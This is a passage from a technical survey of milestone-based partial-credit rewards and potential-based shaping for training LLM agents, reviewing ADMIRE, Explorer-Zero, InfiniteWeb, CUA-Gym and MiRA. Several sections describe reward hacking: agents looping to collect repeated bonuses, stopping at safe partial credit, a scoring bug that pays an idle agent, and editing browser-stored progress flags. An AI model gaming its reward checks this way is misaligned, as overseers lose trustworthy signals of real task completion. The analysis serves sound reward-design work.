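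Experiments with the parts of the reward support this design. Removing the k_t/K term from failed runs lowered scores the most, and adding it to successful runs also lowered them. The term is crude, though, because once a failed run has reached a milestone, every later action gets credit, including the one that ruins the task. Removing the shrinking weight did not lower scores, and on one benchmark it raised them slightly.

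The starting weight matters more. At λ = 0.3, an action in a failed run can earn a bonus of up to 0.45, well below the 1 that every action in a successful run receives for the outcome. At λ = 0.9, the maximum is 1.35, so an action in a failed run can earn more than an unmatched action in a successful one. Zheng and colleagues found that scores declined at weights that high.

The researchers tested ADMIRE on AndroidWorld, a benchmark of 116 tasks in 20 phone apps, and on MobileMiniWob++, which has 92 shorter tasks within a single app. For comparison, they trained the same 7-billion-parameter model with an outcome reward alone and with judged process supervision, in which GPT-4o decided whether each step was helpful. Another version used a fixed list of milestones written by people.

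| Reward used in training | AndroidWorld | AndroidWorld, hard tasks | MobileMiniWob++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 32.8% | 14.3% | 57.6% |
| Outcome reward | 39.7% | 9.5% | 51.1% |
| Judged process reward | 36.2% | 14.3% | 58.8% |
| ADMIRE | 44.0% | 19.0% | 61.1% |
| Fixed milestones written by people | 41.4% | not reported | 63.0% |

On AndroidWorld, ADMIRE beat the outcome reward by five tasks out of 116. Zheng and colleagues report that the overall result is statistically significant, but the result on hard tasks is much weaker evidence. The percentages fit a group of 21 hard tasks, which means the base model solved three, the outcome-trained model two and ADMIRE four. The breakdown by difficulty also implies 42 total successes for the outcome reward, while the overall score implies 46, so the two sets of figures may come from different evaluations.

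ADMIRE and the fixed, human-written list of milestones averaged almost the same over both benchmarks, at 52.6% and 52.2%. The fixed list did better on MobileMiniWob++, although Zheng and colleagues write that ADMIRE wins in every setting. ADMIRE's clearer benefit is that nobody has to write the list. With a smaller 3-billion-parameter model, ADMIRE beat the human-written list on both benchmarks by two to three points.

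A fixed list of milestones can also stop matching how the agent does the task as training goes on. On a task that involves deleting a note, the agent kept reaching the first two of the four fixed milestones during training but seldom reached the others. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to the agent drifting away from the listed route. With revised milestones, it continued to reach all four. This is a single example, but the same could happen with any list that describes one way of doing the task.

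ADMIRE's main limitation is that it can't write a task's milestone list until the agent has completed that task once. After 100 epochs, 83.8% of the training tasks had milestones, and by the end 92.7% did. The agent never completed the remaining tasks, where partial credit would have helped most. The refund agent, which succeeds 2% of the time, would need 50 attempts on average to get its first milestone.

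### How far a similarity match counts as verification

Zheng and colleagues call their milestones verifiable because the list is fixed text and a rule determines whether an action matches it. To measure the rule's accuracy, they had people label 500 pairs of milestones and action descriptions, about half of which were true matches. Sentence-BERT agreed with the labels 81.3% of the time, and GPT-4o 85.39%. Sentence-BERT's true accuracy may be slightly lower, since they used the same pairs to choose the threshold of 0.75.

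Even with a perfect score on this test, the match would not check the environment. The text describes the action, not its effect, so "tap Submit" matches whether the form went through or returned an error. The placeholders also remove specific values, so a milestone such as `Refund <Amount>` matches a refund of any size.

Because the order is strict, a missed match leaves the pointer where it is, and the agent can't earn credit for anything later on the list. If the rule matched each correct action 81.3% of the time, independently, the agent would get credit for all four milestones in only about 44% of perfect runs.

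The method's advantage is speed. Sentence-BERT processed the 500 pairs in 11 seconds, compared with 780 for GPT-4o. Training with ADMIRE took 12.7% longer per epoch than training with the outcome reward alone, while judging every step took 132.8% longer.

A similarity match is therefore better treated as an easily computed estimate of progress. ADMIRE can tolerate matching errors because a program still verifies the final outcome, which carries more weight. The milestone lists appear more reliable than the matching. Human experts rated them 4.42 out of 5 on average, and fewer than 5% of the lists described nonexistent screen elements or put steps in a nonsensical order. A designer could use such a list as a draft and then write a state check for each item.

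### Explorer-Zero: milestones from an agent's own attempts

ADMIRE requires a task, a program that scores the result, and a successful run. Explorer-Zero generates all of these. Liu and colleagues start with two copies of the same language model. One, the *proposer*, learns to invent tasks, and the other, the *solver*, learns to complete them. They take turns training, so the tasks can become harder as the solver improves. In AppWorld, the process goes like this:

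1. The proposer explores the apps for up to 40 turns and declares a task it intends to do.
2. It carries out the task. Whenever it completes a meaningful part, it can save a snapshot that records what has changed since the start.
3. It submits a final description of the task, and the system saves the end state.
4. A filter rejects the task if the description is missing, if two subtasks are redundant, or if the description names an app or object that never appeared in the proposer's run.
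5. The solver starts from the same initial state and sees only the description. A program compares the states it reaches with the snapshots.

The proposer has already done the task, so the task must be possible, and the system needs no model to judge the result. Some subtasks, such as looking up an address, read information without changing anything. For these, the snapshot records the proposer's call and the value it returned, and the solver must obtain the same value.

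If the solver's final state matches the proposer's, its reward is 1. Otherwise, with K snapshots, its reward is

(number of snapshots that matched at any point in the run) / K

The proposer's reward for a valid task is

(1 − |2p − 1|) + 0.3 · K + 0.3 · A

Here p is the share of eight solver runs that succeed, K is the number of subtasks that aren't redundant, and A is the number of different apps the proposer used. The expression in brackets is highest for tasks of medium difficulty. It equals 1 when half the solver's runs succeed and 0 when all or none do. An invalid task receives no reward.

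This formula gives the proposer a reason to add subtasks whether or not they are useful. A task with three subtasks and two apps earns 1.5 even if the solver never completes it, while a task of ideal difficulty with one app and no subtasks earns 1.3. Liu and colleagues looked for padding by tracing which of the proposer's actions contributed to the final task. A larger share of actions contributed with subtasks than without them, so the proposer was not simply inserting irrelevant steps.

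Individual milestones can still be poor. In one late example, the proposer created a music playlist and added four songs to it. It saved snapshots after logging in, after looking through the user's songs and playlists, and after creating the empty playlist. Its instructions excluded setup steps such as logging in, but the filter didn't remove this one. Logging in therefore earned a third of the partial credit, while adding the songs, the main part of the task, had no milestone.

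Snapshots also make the order of work matter, even though Liu and colleagues describe the subtasks as an unordered checklist, because each snapshot contains all the relevant changes since the start. Suppose a proposer creates the return for order 1042, saves a snapshot, issues the refund and saves another. The first snapshot contains only the return, and the second contains both the return and the refund. A solver that issues the refund first never reaches a state with only the return, so it misses the first milestone even though it does both jobs. A check that only requires the return record to exist would pass in either order.

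In AppWorld, the comparison covers only apps that the task mentions and the proposer changed. This prevents unrelated background changes from causing a mismatch, but a solver could damage data in another app and still receive full reward.

The results are nevertheless good. Liu and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter model in several ways and measured how many of AppWorld's standard test tasks it completed:

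| Training | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| None | 25.15% |
| Tasks invented without exploring the apps | 29.46% |
| Tasks from exploration, no subtasks | 45.83% |
| Explorer-Zero, with subtasks | 59.67% |
| Human-written tasks | 62.65% |
| Explorer-Zero, then human-written tasks | 69.20% |

On AppWorld, Explorer-Zero came within three points of training on human-written tasks, which had taken the benchmark's creators five months of work. The gap was wider with a smaller model on two other benchmarks. On one of them, which covers household chores, the solver reached 85.07%, compared with 95.71% after training on human-written tasks.

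Adding subtasks raised the AppWorld score by nearly 14 points, with the largest gains on the most complex tasks. But the subtasks changed both the solver's reward and the tasks that the proposer invented. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment does not separate the two effects, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from partial credit.

### Checks that a model writes as code

Snapshots are easy to collect but inflexible, because they can only be compared with other states. A coding model can instead write a program that tests for particular facts. InfiniteWeb uses GPT-5 to generate websites, each with eight to ten tasks and a program to score each task. A website costs about $1.93, or roughly 20 cents per task.

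One task asks the agent to subscribe to a restaurant's newsletter with weekly specials. The scoring program adds up three weighted checkpoints:

- *Attempt* (0.35): the site has logged a subscription attempt with a valid email address and the weekly specials selected.
- *Record* (0.30): the saved subscription has the same email address as the attempt.
- *Confirmation* (0.35): the confirmation refers to the same subscription as the attempt.

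The code that Zhang and colleagues print for this example contains an error. The confirmation checkpoint passes if the subscription number in the confirmation equals the one in the attempt. Before the agent has done anything, neither number exists. JavaScript treats two undefined values as equal, so the checkpoint passes and an agent that does nothing scores 0.35.

Another weakness is that the website keeps both its records and its progress flags in the browser's local storage. An agent that can edit the records can edit the flags too, which undermines Zhang and colleagues' argument that an agent can't cheat by editing the records because the flags would be missing. This would matter for an agent that can open the browser's developer tools or run its own code, but probably not for one that only clicks and types on the page.

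Human reviewers approved 95 of 100 sampled tasks. They checked whether the instruction was clear and whether the program correctly recognised a completed task, so they could have missed an error that affects only partial credit.

Zhang and colleagues also measured how many tasks could provide a learning signal by running a 7-billion-parameter agent four times on each of 4,000 tasks and counting the tasks on which its scores differed. The scores differed on 174 tasks with all-or-nothing scoring and on 767 with weighted checkpoints, which still left 81% of the tasks without a signal. Faulty checkpoints can also make scores differ, so the count doesn't show whether the differences reflect real progress. Training on 600 tasks raised the agent's OSWorld score from 24.5% to 31.4%, but they did not train a second agent with all-or-nothing rewards for comparison.

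In *CUA-Gym*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) use one coding agent to prepare an example solution and another to write the scoring program. They separate the two jobs because a model that does both tends to write a program that checks whether the agent being scored followed the steps of the example solution, not whether it completed the task. The first coding agent, the *generator*, writes a script that sets up the starting state and another that produces a correct final state, and runs them on separate virtual machines. The second, the *discriminator*, writes the scoring program from the task description. It can inspect the state of both machines but can't see the generator's scripts.

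The system accepts a task only if five conditions hold:

1. The setup script runs without errors.
2. The solution script runs without errors.
3. The correct final state scores exactly 1.
4. The starting state scores exactly 0.
5. The scoring program contains none of a list of forbidden patterns.

The fourth condition would have caught the error in the newsletter example. The forbidden patterns are signs of an empty check, such as a function that always returns success, points awarded just because a file exists, or the comment "assume this is correct" with no code behind it. If a task fails, the agents get up to five rounds to fix it.

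Tasks that pass go through two more filters. First, several language models vote on whether each task is clear and whether its scoring is sound. Then a strong model attempts the task several times, and a separate judge compares the final screenshots with a list of criteria. If the judge and the scoring program disagree too often, the program is sent back for revision. The filters removed about 12% of the tasks, leaving 32,112. Training on a sample of these raised a 35-billion-parameter model's score on a revised version of OSWorld from 54.5% to 62.1%, and a 397-billion-parameter model's score from 62.2% to 72.6%.

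The five conditions don't test intermediate scores. A refund checker that gave 0.9 for creating the return record and 0.1 for everything else would meet all of them. The scan for empty checks is also easy to evade by accident. A sample scoring program in CUA-Gym's documentation awards 0.25 if the first message in a chat channel has changed, whatever the message says. This is the same mistake as awarding points just because a file exists, which is the only version the scan looks for.

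Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their programs read only the final state and so can't distinguish a careful edit from a destructive sequence of actions that ends in the same state.

### Testing the set before training

A set of milestones can be poor even if each check works correctly. A designer can test the set by recording a batch of runs and comparing the milestones each run passed with its final result. Suppose a fairly strong model attempts the refund task 100 times and succeeds 30 times.

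The number of milestones should depend on where runs fail. If most of the 70 failed runs stop between opening the order and creating the return, another milestone in that gap would separate the runs that got further from the rest. If two milestones almost always pass together, the second adds almost no information and mainly gives that part of the task extra weight.

That weight can be large. Suppose the designer replaces "opened the right order" with four milestones: logging in, finding the orders page, searching for 1042 and opening it. The list now has seven items, and a run that opens the order and stops scores 4/7, or 0.57, instead of 0.25. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* weights its subtasks equally by default but allows a higher weight for the final goal, which would reduce this effect.

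Some evidence suggests that more milestones help, but it comes from mathematics. *Milestones over Outcome* (2026) trained models on geometry problems with verifiable intermediate results and randomly hid some of those results from the reward. Average accuracy on five benchmarks fell from 37.01% with all the intermediate results to 33.49% with only the final answer. On one test of general reasoning, however, the model did best with 30% of the intermediate results hidden. The best number of milestones probably varies from task to task, and we can learn little about how to choose them from an experiment that hid them at random.

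As in ToolSandbox, the order of milestones should count only where the task requires it. If the shop lets staff issue a refund before creating the return, a strictly ordered list penalises a valid run. Under ADMIRE's rule, the refund would come too early to match, the pointer would later stop at the refund milestone, and the run would lose credit for both the refund and the notification. The designer can test whether an order is required by trying to complete the task in a different one.

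Recorded runs can show whether agents follow the expected order, but not whether the task requires it. *A Subgoal-driven RL Framework for Improving Long-Horizon Web Agents* (2026), a later version of the MiRA paper, plots when agents complete each subgoal. Before training, most got no further than the first two. By the final phase, they completed the subgoals in sequence. This shows that the sequence is workable, but agents would be expected to follow it after earning rewards for those subgoals.

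The designer should check the successful runs for valid routes that the milestones miss. Every milestone meant to be necessary should pass in all 30 of these runs. Suppose four of them never opened order 1042 because the agent used a refund button on the search page. Opening the order is then not necessary, and a failed run that took the same route would get less credit than it deserved. The designer could drop the milestone or accept either way of selecting the order.

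Even if all 30 successful runs pass a milestone, other routes to success may skip it. The true share of successes that miss it could still be as high as about 10%, at 95% confidence. The runs should also come from several agents, and ideally from people too, because successes by one agent tend to follow the same path.

Finally, passing more milestones should predict success. Counting them at the end of the run is almost circular, since success requires all four. A better test counts them partway through. Suppose the results after ten actions look like this:

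| Milestones passed after ten actions | Runs | Later succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 4 (10%) |
| 1 | 35 | 9 (26%) |
| 2 | 25 | 17 (68%) |

The count is informative here. A milestone for logging in would probably fail the same test. If 96 of the 100 runs had logged in and 29 of those had succeeded, knowing that a run had logged in would barely help the designer predict whether it would succeed. Repeated measurements during a run also help because, according to *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), they show whether progress continues, stalls or is lost.

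A milestone can predict success without contributing to it if the agent reaches it mainly in runs where it understood the task. To check, the designer can save the environment just before and just after the milestone, then let the agent continue several times from each point with the same number of actions remaining. If the success rate is no higher from the later point, reaching the milestone does not bring this agent closer to the goal. This test requires many extra runs, but in domains with an exact solver, a program can calculate the value of each state directly.

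The designer should revise the set on one batch of runs and test it on another, since a set adjusted to fit 100 runs will look better on those runs than on new ones. The designer should also repeat the test during training. If more runs pass milestones but the success rate stays flat, the agent may be learning to collect partial credit and stop. BEACON's results show a healthier pattern on household chores, where the share of runs that reached a milestone but failed the task had fallen to 13% by the end of training.

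## Turning passed checks into reward without changing the goal

Once a set of milestones has passed these tests, the designer must decide how much reward each one earns. Some obvious choices teach the agent to do something other than the task, even when every check is correct.

### Repeated payment and safe failure

Suppose a completed refund earns a reward of 1, and the designer adds a bonus of 0.25 each time the agent creates a return record for order 1042. A successful run that creates the record once earns 1.25. An agent that repeatedly creates and deletes the record, without completing the refund, matches that total after five creations and exceeds it after six. With 50 actions, it could create the record 25 times and earn 6.25.

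Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm ran into this problem in 1998, when they trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it learned to circle its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres. Klassen (2016), in a set of lecture slides titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes their account and gives a simple numerical example. The agent loses 1 point for every move and gets 100 for reaching the goal. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 points for each move in the right direction. The agent now gains 2 points when it moves forward and loses 1 when it moves back, so it can gain points forever by going back and forth.

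Partial credit can also favour the wrong policy without any loop. Suppose a successful run earns 1 and a failed run earns w times the share of milestones it passed, where w is a weight the designer chooses. A cautious policy always opens the order, creates the return, refunds $40 and stops without notifying the customer. It never succeeds, but it passes three of the four milestones and earns 0.75w. A bolder policy completes the task 60% of the time and otherwise loses all its progress, so it earns 0.6 on average. If w is 1, training favours the cautious policy. The bolder one earns more only if 0.75w < 0.6, so w must be below 0.8.

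The same comparison works for any two policies. Let p be a policy's success rate and f the average share of milestones that its failed runs pass. Its average reward is p + (1 − p) · w · f. If policy B succeeds more often than policy A, it also earns more when

w · [(1 − p_A) · f_A − (1 − p_B) · f_B] < p_B − p_A

The right-hand side is B's lead in success rate, and the bracket is A's lead in partial credit. If A has no lead in partial credit, any positive weight is safe. In the refund task, the bolder policy's failed runs would probably keep their credit for opening the order, since the agent can't undo that. Then f_B is 0.25 and the limit on w rises from 0.8 to 0.92. But if the bolder policy succeeds only 2% of the time and earns no partial credit when it fails, the limit falls to 0.027. A moderate weight therefore protects a policy that already succeeds fairly often, but early in training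 the partial credit can outweigh the agent's rare successes.

### Rewarding changes in progress

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of extra reward that avoids both problems. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, which says how much progress the state represents. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives

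F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

on top of the task's own reward. Here γ is the discount factor, a number up to 1 that makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 1, there is no discount.

In the refund task, the potential can be the share of milestones passed. With γ = 1, creating the return then adds 0.25 to the reward and deleting it subtracts 0.25, so repeating the loop gains nothing. In Klassen's example, a move back now gives a reward of −4 instead of −1. Going forward and back gives −2 in total, the same as before the designer added a bonus.

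The theorem states that every policy that is optimal with this extra reward is also optimal without it, and vice versa. Klassen notes that near-optimal policies keep their standing too. The guarantee has conditions:

- The potential depends on the state, not on the action the agent chooses there.
- The formula uses the same γ as the task's own reward.
- The potential is zero when the run ends.
- If γ = 1, every run must end eventually.

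The reason is a sum in which almost everything cancels. *Robo-Dopamine* (2025), which applies the method to robots, writes it out for a run of T steps:

Σ γ^t · [γΦ(s_{t+1}) − Φ(s_t)] = γ^T · Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0), summing from t = 0 to T − 1

Over a run, the potential of each intermediate state is added when the agent arrives and subtracted when it leaves, so only the potentials of the first and last states remain. If the last potential is zero, the extra reward adds up to −Φ(s_0) for every run from the same starting state. Adding the same constant to every run can't change which policy earns the most. This is true regardless of what the agent can see, so the potential can use database records that are hidden from it.

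*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains why the potential must be zero at the end of a run. The formula normally subtracts a state's potential at the next step, but the last state has no next step, so any remaining potential would stay in the total. The program therefore has to subtract it when the run ends, which takes 0.75 from the cautious refund policy's total. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that if a model learns the potential from data, the designer must set the final potential to zero explicitly, because training won't necessarily do so.

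The table compares the total reward for three runs, including 1 for success:

| Run | 0.25 for each return created | Change in potential, final value kept | Change in potential, zero at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completes the refund | 1.25 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| Stops after three milestones | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Opens the order, creates the return six times and stops | 1.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

Paying for changes in potential is enough to stop repeated payment. Stopping the safe failure in general also requires the zero at the end.

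Ng and colleagues already used milestones in this way. In one of their tests, as Klassen describes it, an agent on a grid had five subgoals: collect four flags in order, then reach a goal. Each step gave a reward of −1. The potential was −t · (5 − n − 0.5)/5, where n was the number of subgoals done and t was the estimated number of steps for the whole journey. This was a rough estimate of the reward still to come, and each flag raised it by t/5.

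The ideal potential for a state is the total reward the best policy would earn on average from that state onward. With this potential, the agent can choose well by looking only one step ahead. A count of milestones is a useful substitute if it tracks the chance of success, and the test after ten actions in the previous section measures whether it does. The guarantee holds even with a bad potential, so the best policy stays the same, but the agent may take longer to find it.

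Some milestones, such as opening the order, are recorded only in the event log. *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) extends the proof to potentials that depend on all the states visited so far, so a potential can give credit for milestones reached earlier as well as for those that hold in the current state.

The 1999 paper *Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves that the potential-based form is necessary unless the designer knows more about the environment. Any other change to the rewards, apart from rescaling them all by a positive factor, can make a worse policy optimal in some environment.

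### Why protected shaping leaves failed groups without a signal

With γ = 1 and a potential of zero at the end, run i in a GRPO group has a total reward of R_i − Φ(s_0). The group's mean also falls by Φ(s_0), so shaping doesn't change the difference between each run's reward and the mean. If all eight refund attempts fail, every advantage is still zero.

*ProCredit* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) makes this point and therefore keeps the final potential in the score. It trains agents with the same executable tests that decide whether a task has succeeded, and its potential is the share of those tests that pass. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) reached a similar conclusion outside language models: if shaping leaves every run's total reward unchanged, the agent can't learn from those totals how close it came to the goal.

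A designer who compares whole runs therefore has to choose between keeping the theorem's protection and giving different totals to two failed runs from the same starting state.

Protected shaping can still help a method that scores actions separately, provided the method doesn't add up all the rewards to the end of the run. From any state s, the remaining shaping rewards sum to −Φ(s) whatever the agent does next, so that sum doesn't distinguish between actions. The method has to use the rewards that arrive soon after the action, but not only the immediate one, because the penalty at the end would then discourage the agent from finishing.

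The usual solution is a *critic*, a model trained to predict the reward still to come from each state. With γ = 1, it gives an action the advantage

A = r + Φ(s′) − Φ(s) + V(s′) − V(s)

where r is the task's own reward for the step and V is the critic's prediction. Suppose that V starts at zero everywhere. Creating the return then has an advantage of 0.25, even in a run that later fails.

As training continues, the critic learns that the potential added to the reward will later be subtracted. Suppose the agent's chance of success is 2% before the return exists and 5% afterwards. The correct predictions are 0.02 − 0.25 = −0.23 and 0.05 − 0.50 = −0.45, so the advantage of creating the return becomes 0.25 − 0.45 + 0.23 = 0.03, which is exactly the increase in the chance of success. The potential guides the agent early in training but no longer affects the advantage once the critic is accurate.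 *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) proves a formal version of this. For several algorithms that learn such predictions, shaping has the same effect as starting the predictions at the potential instead of at zero.

### What unprotected partial credit preserves

Losing the general guarantee doesn't mean that partial credit always changes the goal. *ProCredit* scores a run as

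S = R + c · Φ_T

where R is 1 for success and 0 for failure, Φ_T is the share of tests that pass at the end, and c is a positive weight. The tests in Φ all fail at the start. Ma and colleagues prove two properties. Every successful run scores at least 1 more than any failed run, whatever the value of c. And if some policy can complete the task every time, the policies with the highest average score are exactly those that always succeed. The highest possible average is 1 + c, and a policy can reach it only by succeeding in every run.

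*Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026) relies on the same condition for its form of partial credit. A failed run can pass many intermediate points and outscore a success that took another route, so the paper gives full credit for earlier points once a later one makes them unnecessary. In the refund task, a successful run should likewise get full credit even if the agent refunded the lamp from the search page without opening the order.

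AppWorld meets the condition because its apps behave the same way every time and each task has a reference solution. If a shop's payment service sometimes fails, the condition doesn't hold, and c determines how much success counts relative to partial completion in the score. With *ProCredit*'s setting of c = 0.5, losing 10 percentage points of success lowers the score as much as losing 20 points of average completion.

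Even when a perfect policy exists, training begins with imperfect ones, and the proofs don't guarantee that the score ranks imperfect policies by success rate. Dividing the score by 1 + c makes it equivalent to partial credit with w = c/(1 + c), which is 1/3 at c = 0.5. By the inequality above, a policy that always stops after three of four milestones then scores higher than one that succeeds less than 25% of the time and scores zero otherwise.

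Training can also drift towards mediocre results simply because they are common. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, prove that this attraction can stall learning for an arbitrarily long time. In their simplest case, the training algorithm strengthens the policy's preference for a result at a rate of

probability of the result × (its reward − the average reward)

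The refund agent from the introduction succeeds in 2% of its runs and stops after three milestones in 9.8%. If w = 1, its average reward is 0.265. The push towards success is 0.02 × 0.735, or about 0.015, while the push towards stopping after three milestones is 0.098 × 0.485, or about 0.048. The algorithm therefore reinforces stopping after three milestones about three times as fast as it reinforces success. At w = 1/3, the push towards success is slightly stronger (0.018 against 0.015).

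This calculation treats success and the near miss as unrelated results. In a real agent they share most of their actions, so learning to issue the correct refund should also make complete runs more likely. Partial credit depends on that overlap to help, so it is riskier when the easy milestones lie on a route that doesn't lead to success. Shang and colleagues' proof covers a simplified setting with a single task, but they also found in experiments that rewarding partly correct answers can harm training when the model is much more likely to produce them than fully correct ones.

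With GRPO, a small weight doesn't necessarily have a small effect. In a group where every run fails, each reward is w times the share of milestones passed. The standard deviation of these rewards is also proportional to w, so w cancels when GRPO divides by the standard deviation. The all-failed group in the introduction gets advantages from −1.07 to +1.78 whether w is 0.5 or 0.05. Every run fails in about 85% of the refund agent's groups, and in those groups capping w doesn't limit the milestones' influence.

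*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) demonstrated this cancellation with a different bonus. Agents doing simulated household tasks received a small reward for predicting what they would observe next. Wang tried weights of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1 for this reward, and the final success rate was 1% or less each time. The agents had learned to stay where everything was easy to predict. Removing only the division by the standard deviation restored performance to the level of an agent trained without the bonus.

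Milestones don't necessarily cause the same collapse, because an agent can't earn milestone credit just by making its surroundings predictable. But the cancellation still applies to them. To let w control the strength of partial credit in failed groups, a designer can subtract the mean without dividing by the standard deviation.

*ProCredit*'s experiments suggest that adding partial credit to the score for a whole run may not be enough to improve results. During training, 55% of the 4-billion-parameter model's all-failed groups and 39% of the 9-billion-parameter model's contained runs with different amounts of progress, so partial credit did create a signal. But adding final progress to the outcome changed the share of AppWorld's standard test tasks completed by only −0.9, +2.0 and +1.4 points for models with 4, 9 and 35 billion parameters. On a harder set, the changes were +1.3, +1.4 and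 −1.7 points. Each figure averages three training runs, whose results typically varied by one to four points, so none of these differences is convincing. The version that also credited each turn for its own progress did better at every model size.

### MiRA: a learned measure of progress

MiRA uses milestones to train a critic of progress instead of giving each run one partial score. Its developers at Google DeepMind published a first version in March 2026 and a revised one, *A Subgoal-driven RL Framework for Improving Long-Horizon Web Agents*, in November. The method starts from Gemma 3, an open model with 12 billion parameters that has already learned from examples of web tasks, and works as follows:

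1. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger language model, reads the task and a screenshot of the first page and writes four subgoals. For "Tell me the grand total of invoice 000000002", they are to go to the invoices section, search for the invoice, open it and find the total.
2. Gemini also decides after each step which subgoals the agent has completed. A separate model judges whether the whole task succeeded.
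3. Each step of a successful run gets a progress label between 0 and 1. Labels rise in a straight line between completed subgoals. If the agent completes the first of four subgoals at step 4 and the second at step 8, step 6 gets 0.375. The label reaches 1 only at the end of the run, so the last checks and clicks also count as progress.
4. A *progress critic* learns to predict these labels from the task, the agent's past actions and the current page.
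5. During training, the agent receives the outcome reward plus α times the change in predicted progress, where α is the shaping weight.

The progress critic learns only from successful runs. Its initial training data also excludes runs of 15 steps or more and runs in which the agent repeats the same action more than five times. Its predictions therefore reflect short, direct solutions, and its training includes few examples of an agent undoing its own work.

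To test the subgoals, the developers compared the share an agent completed with whether its run actually succeeded. The share had an AUROC of 0.84, which means that a randomly chosen successful run will have completed more subgoals than a randomly chosen failed run about 84% of the time, counting ties as half. Completing all four subgoals was a less reliable sign of success. 79% of the runs that did so succeeded (the precision), and only 60% of successful runs had completed all four (the recall).

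A recall of 0.60 means that 40% of successful runs missed at least one subgoal, either because the agent took another valid route or because the checker made a mistake. By the standard in the previous section, many of these subgoals are not necessary. A reward that required all four would penalise many successful runs, while a graded measure would penalise them less. The validation runs also came from an agent already trained with MiRA, which may have made agreement look better than it would be at the start of training. With the same subgoals, the AUROC was 0.79 for a weaker agent and 0.91 for Gemini itself.

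The developers also tried three to six subgoals per task. More subgoals raised precision from 0.73 to 0.85, because completing a longer list is stronger evidence of success, but lowered recall from 0.61 to 0.56.

#### Why the theorem does not cover MiRA

In the March version, Wang and colleagues wrote that using milestones only as auxiliary rewards guarantees they don't bias the agent against the real objective. In the November version, they withdrew this claim and stated that the theorem of Ng and colleagues does not apply, for two reasons.

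MiRA rewards the plain difference P(s′) − P(s), where P is the predicted progress, but discounts later rewards with γ = 0.9. As a result, equal gains and losses in progress no longer cancel. If progress rises by 0.25 at one step and falls by 0.25 at the next, the fall counts as only 0.225, so the agent keeps 0.025 before weighting. The effect is small, but it favours early progress over lasting progress.

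The other reason is MiRA's second critic, which predicts only whether the run will succeed. In the calculation with the return record, the bonus disappeared because the critic had learned to predict the shaping rewards. MiRA's outcome critic doesn't predict them, so they keep influencing the agent.

This separation seems to help in practice. In a controlled comparison, the success rate was 30.9% without progress rewards, 32.8% when the outcome critic learned from the combined rewards, and 36.4% when it learned from outcomes alone. The developers call the result a useful training signal and do not claim that it preserves the best policy.

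#### Results and the effect of the weight

The main test was WebArena-Lite, a set of 165 tasks on five kinds of website. MiRA completed 43.0% of them, compared with 35.1% for WebRL, an earlier training method, a difference of about 13 tasks. Both used the same model and starting point and trained for six rounds. Without the progress critic, MiRA levelled off at about 35%, which suggests that most of the gain came from the progress rewards.

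The largest gains were 13 to 14 points each, on the software-development site GitLab and in a shop's admin system, while map tasks did not improve. On the full WebArena benchmark of 812 tasks, MiRA reached 30.4% and WebRL 24.0%. With a different 8-billion-parameter model, MiRA's lead on WebArena-Lite shrank to 2.4 points (41.2% against 38.8%), and each score had a standard error of more than one point.

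After this training, the agent got stuck in the middle of a task less often (about 21% of cases, down from 33%) but stopped in the wrong place more often (about 31%). The developers suggest that agents learn to finish even when they are unsure because training rewards successful endings so strongly. They also note that the model judging success often checked whether the agent had reached the right page without confirming the details of its answer.

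A separate set of experiments varied the shaping weight:

| Shaping weight α | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30.9% |
| 0.1 | 31.5% |
| 0.3 | 36.4% |
| 0.5 | 28.5% |
| 0.8 | 25.5% |

A weight of 0.3 added 5.5 points, but 0.5 was worse than no shaping. The developers attribute this to the agent pursuing subgoals at the expense of the task when the weight is high. They describe the tasks used to compare weights as a held-out validation set, but all five percentages are consistent with a set of 165 tasks, the size of WebArena-Lite. If they chose the weight on the same tasks that produced the main result, the 43.0% somewhat overstates the agent's performance.

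Rewards for intermediate steps in mathematics were similarly sensitive to weight, and even a good measure of progress can do harm when weighted too heavily. Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, estimated the value of each step by sampling several continuations from it. At low weights, the result was within three points of training on final answers alone. At a high weight, accuracy fell by 12.4 points, even though the direction of the reward should still have improved it.

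### Practical safeguards

Developers who give up the theorem's protection use simpler limits. The table compares these with the two potential-based rewards:

| Design | Repeated payment | Safe failure | Can it separate failed runs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in potential, zero at the end | Prevented | Prevented | No |
| Change in potential, final value kept | Prevented | Possible if the weight is too high | Yes |
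| One payment per milestone | Prevented | Possible if the weight is too high | Yes |
| Cap on the total bonus | Limited | Possible unless the cap is low enough | Yes, until runs reach the cap |
| Decay during training | Possible early on | Possible early on | Yes, until the bonus disappears |
| Bonus only for successful runs | Possible within successful runs | Prevented if the bonus is small | No |

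*StructRL* (2026), a method for training robots on long tasks, rewards each subtask at most once, and only after the robot has completed that subtask's prerequisites. In the refund task, this would stop the agent from earning repeated rewards by creating and deleting returns. It would not penalize the agent for deleting the return afterwards, so it shares the weakness of historical credit.

A cap limits the harm a bad bonus can do. *LexiHorizon* (2026) trains agents to search for information, and its bonus for using search tools stops growing after 30 calls. The agent receives the bonus only if a language model judges its answer at least partly correct, so fruitless searching earns nothing. Correctness accounts for up to 0.9 of the reward, which leaves little for the bonus. This is a sound way to encourage thorough searching in runs that produce useful answers, but it can't help when every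 answer in the group earns zero.

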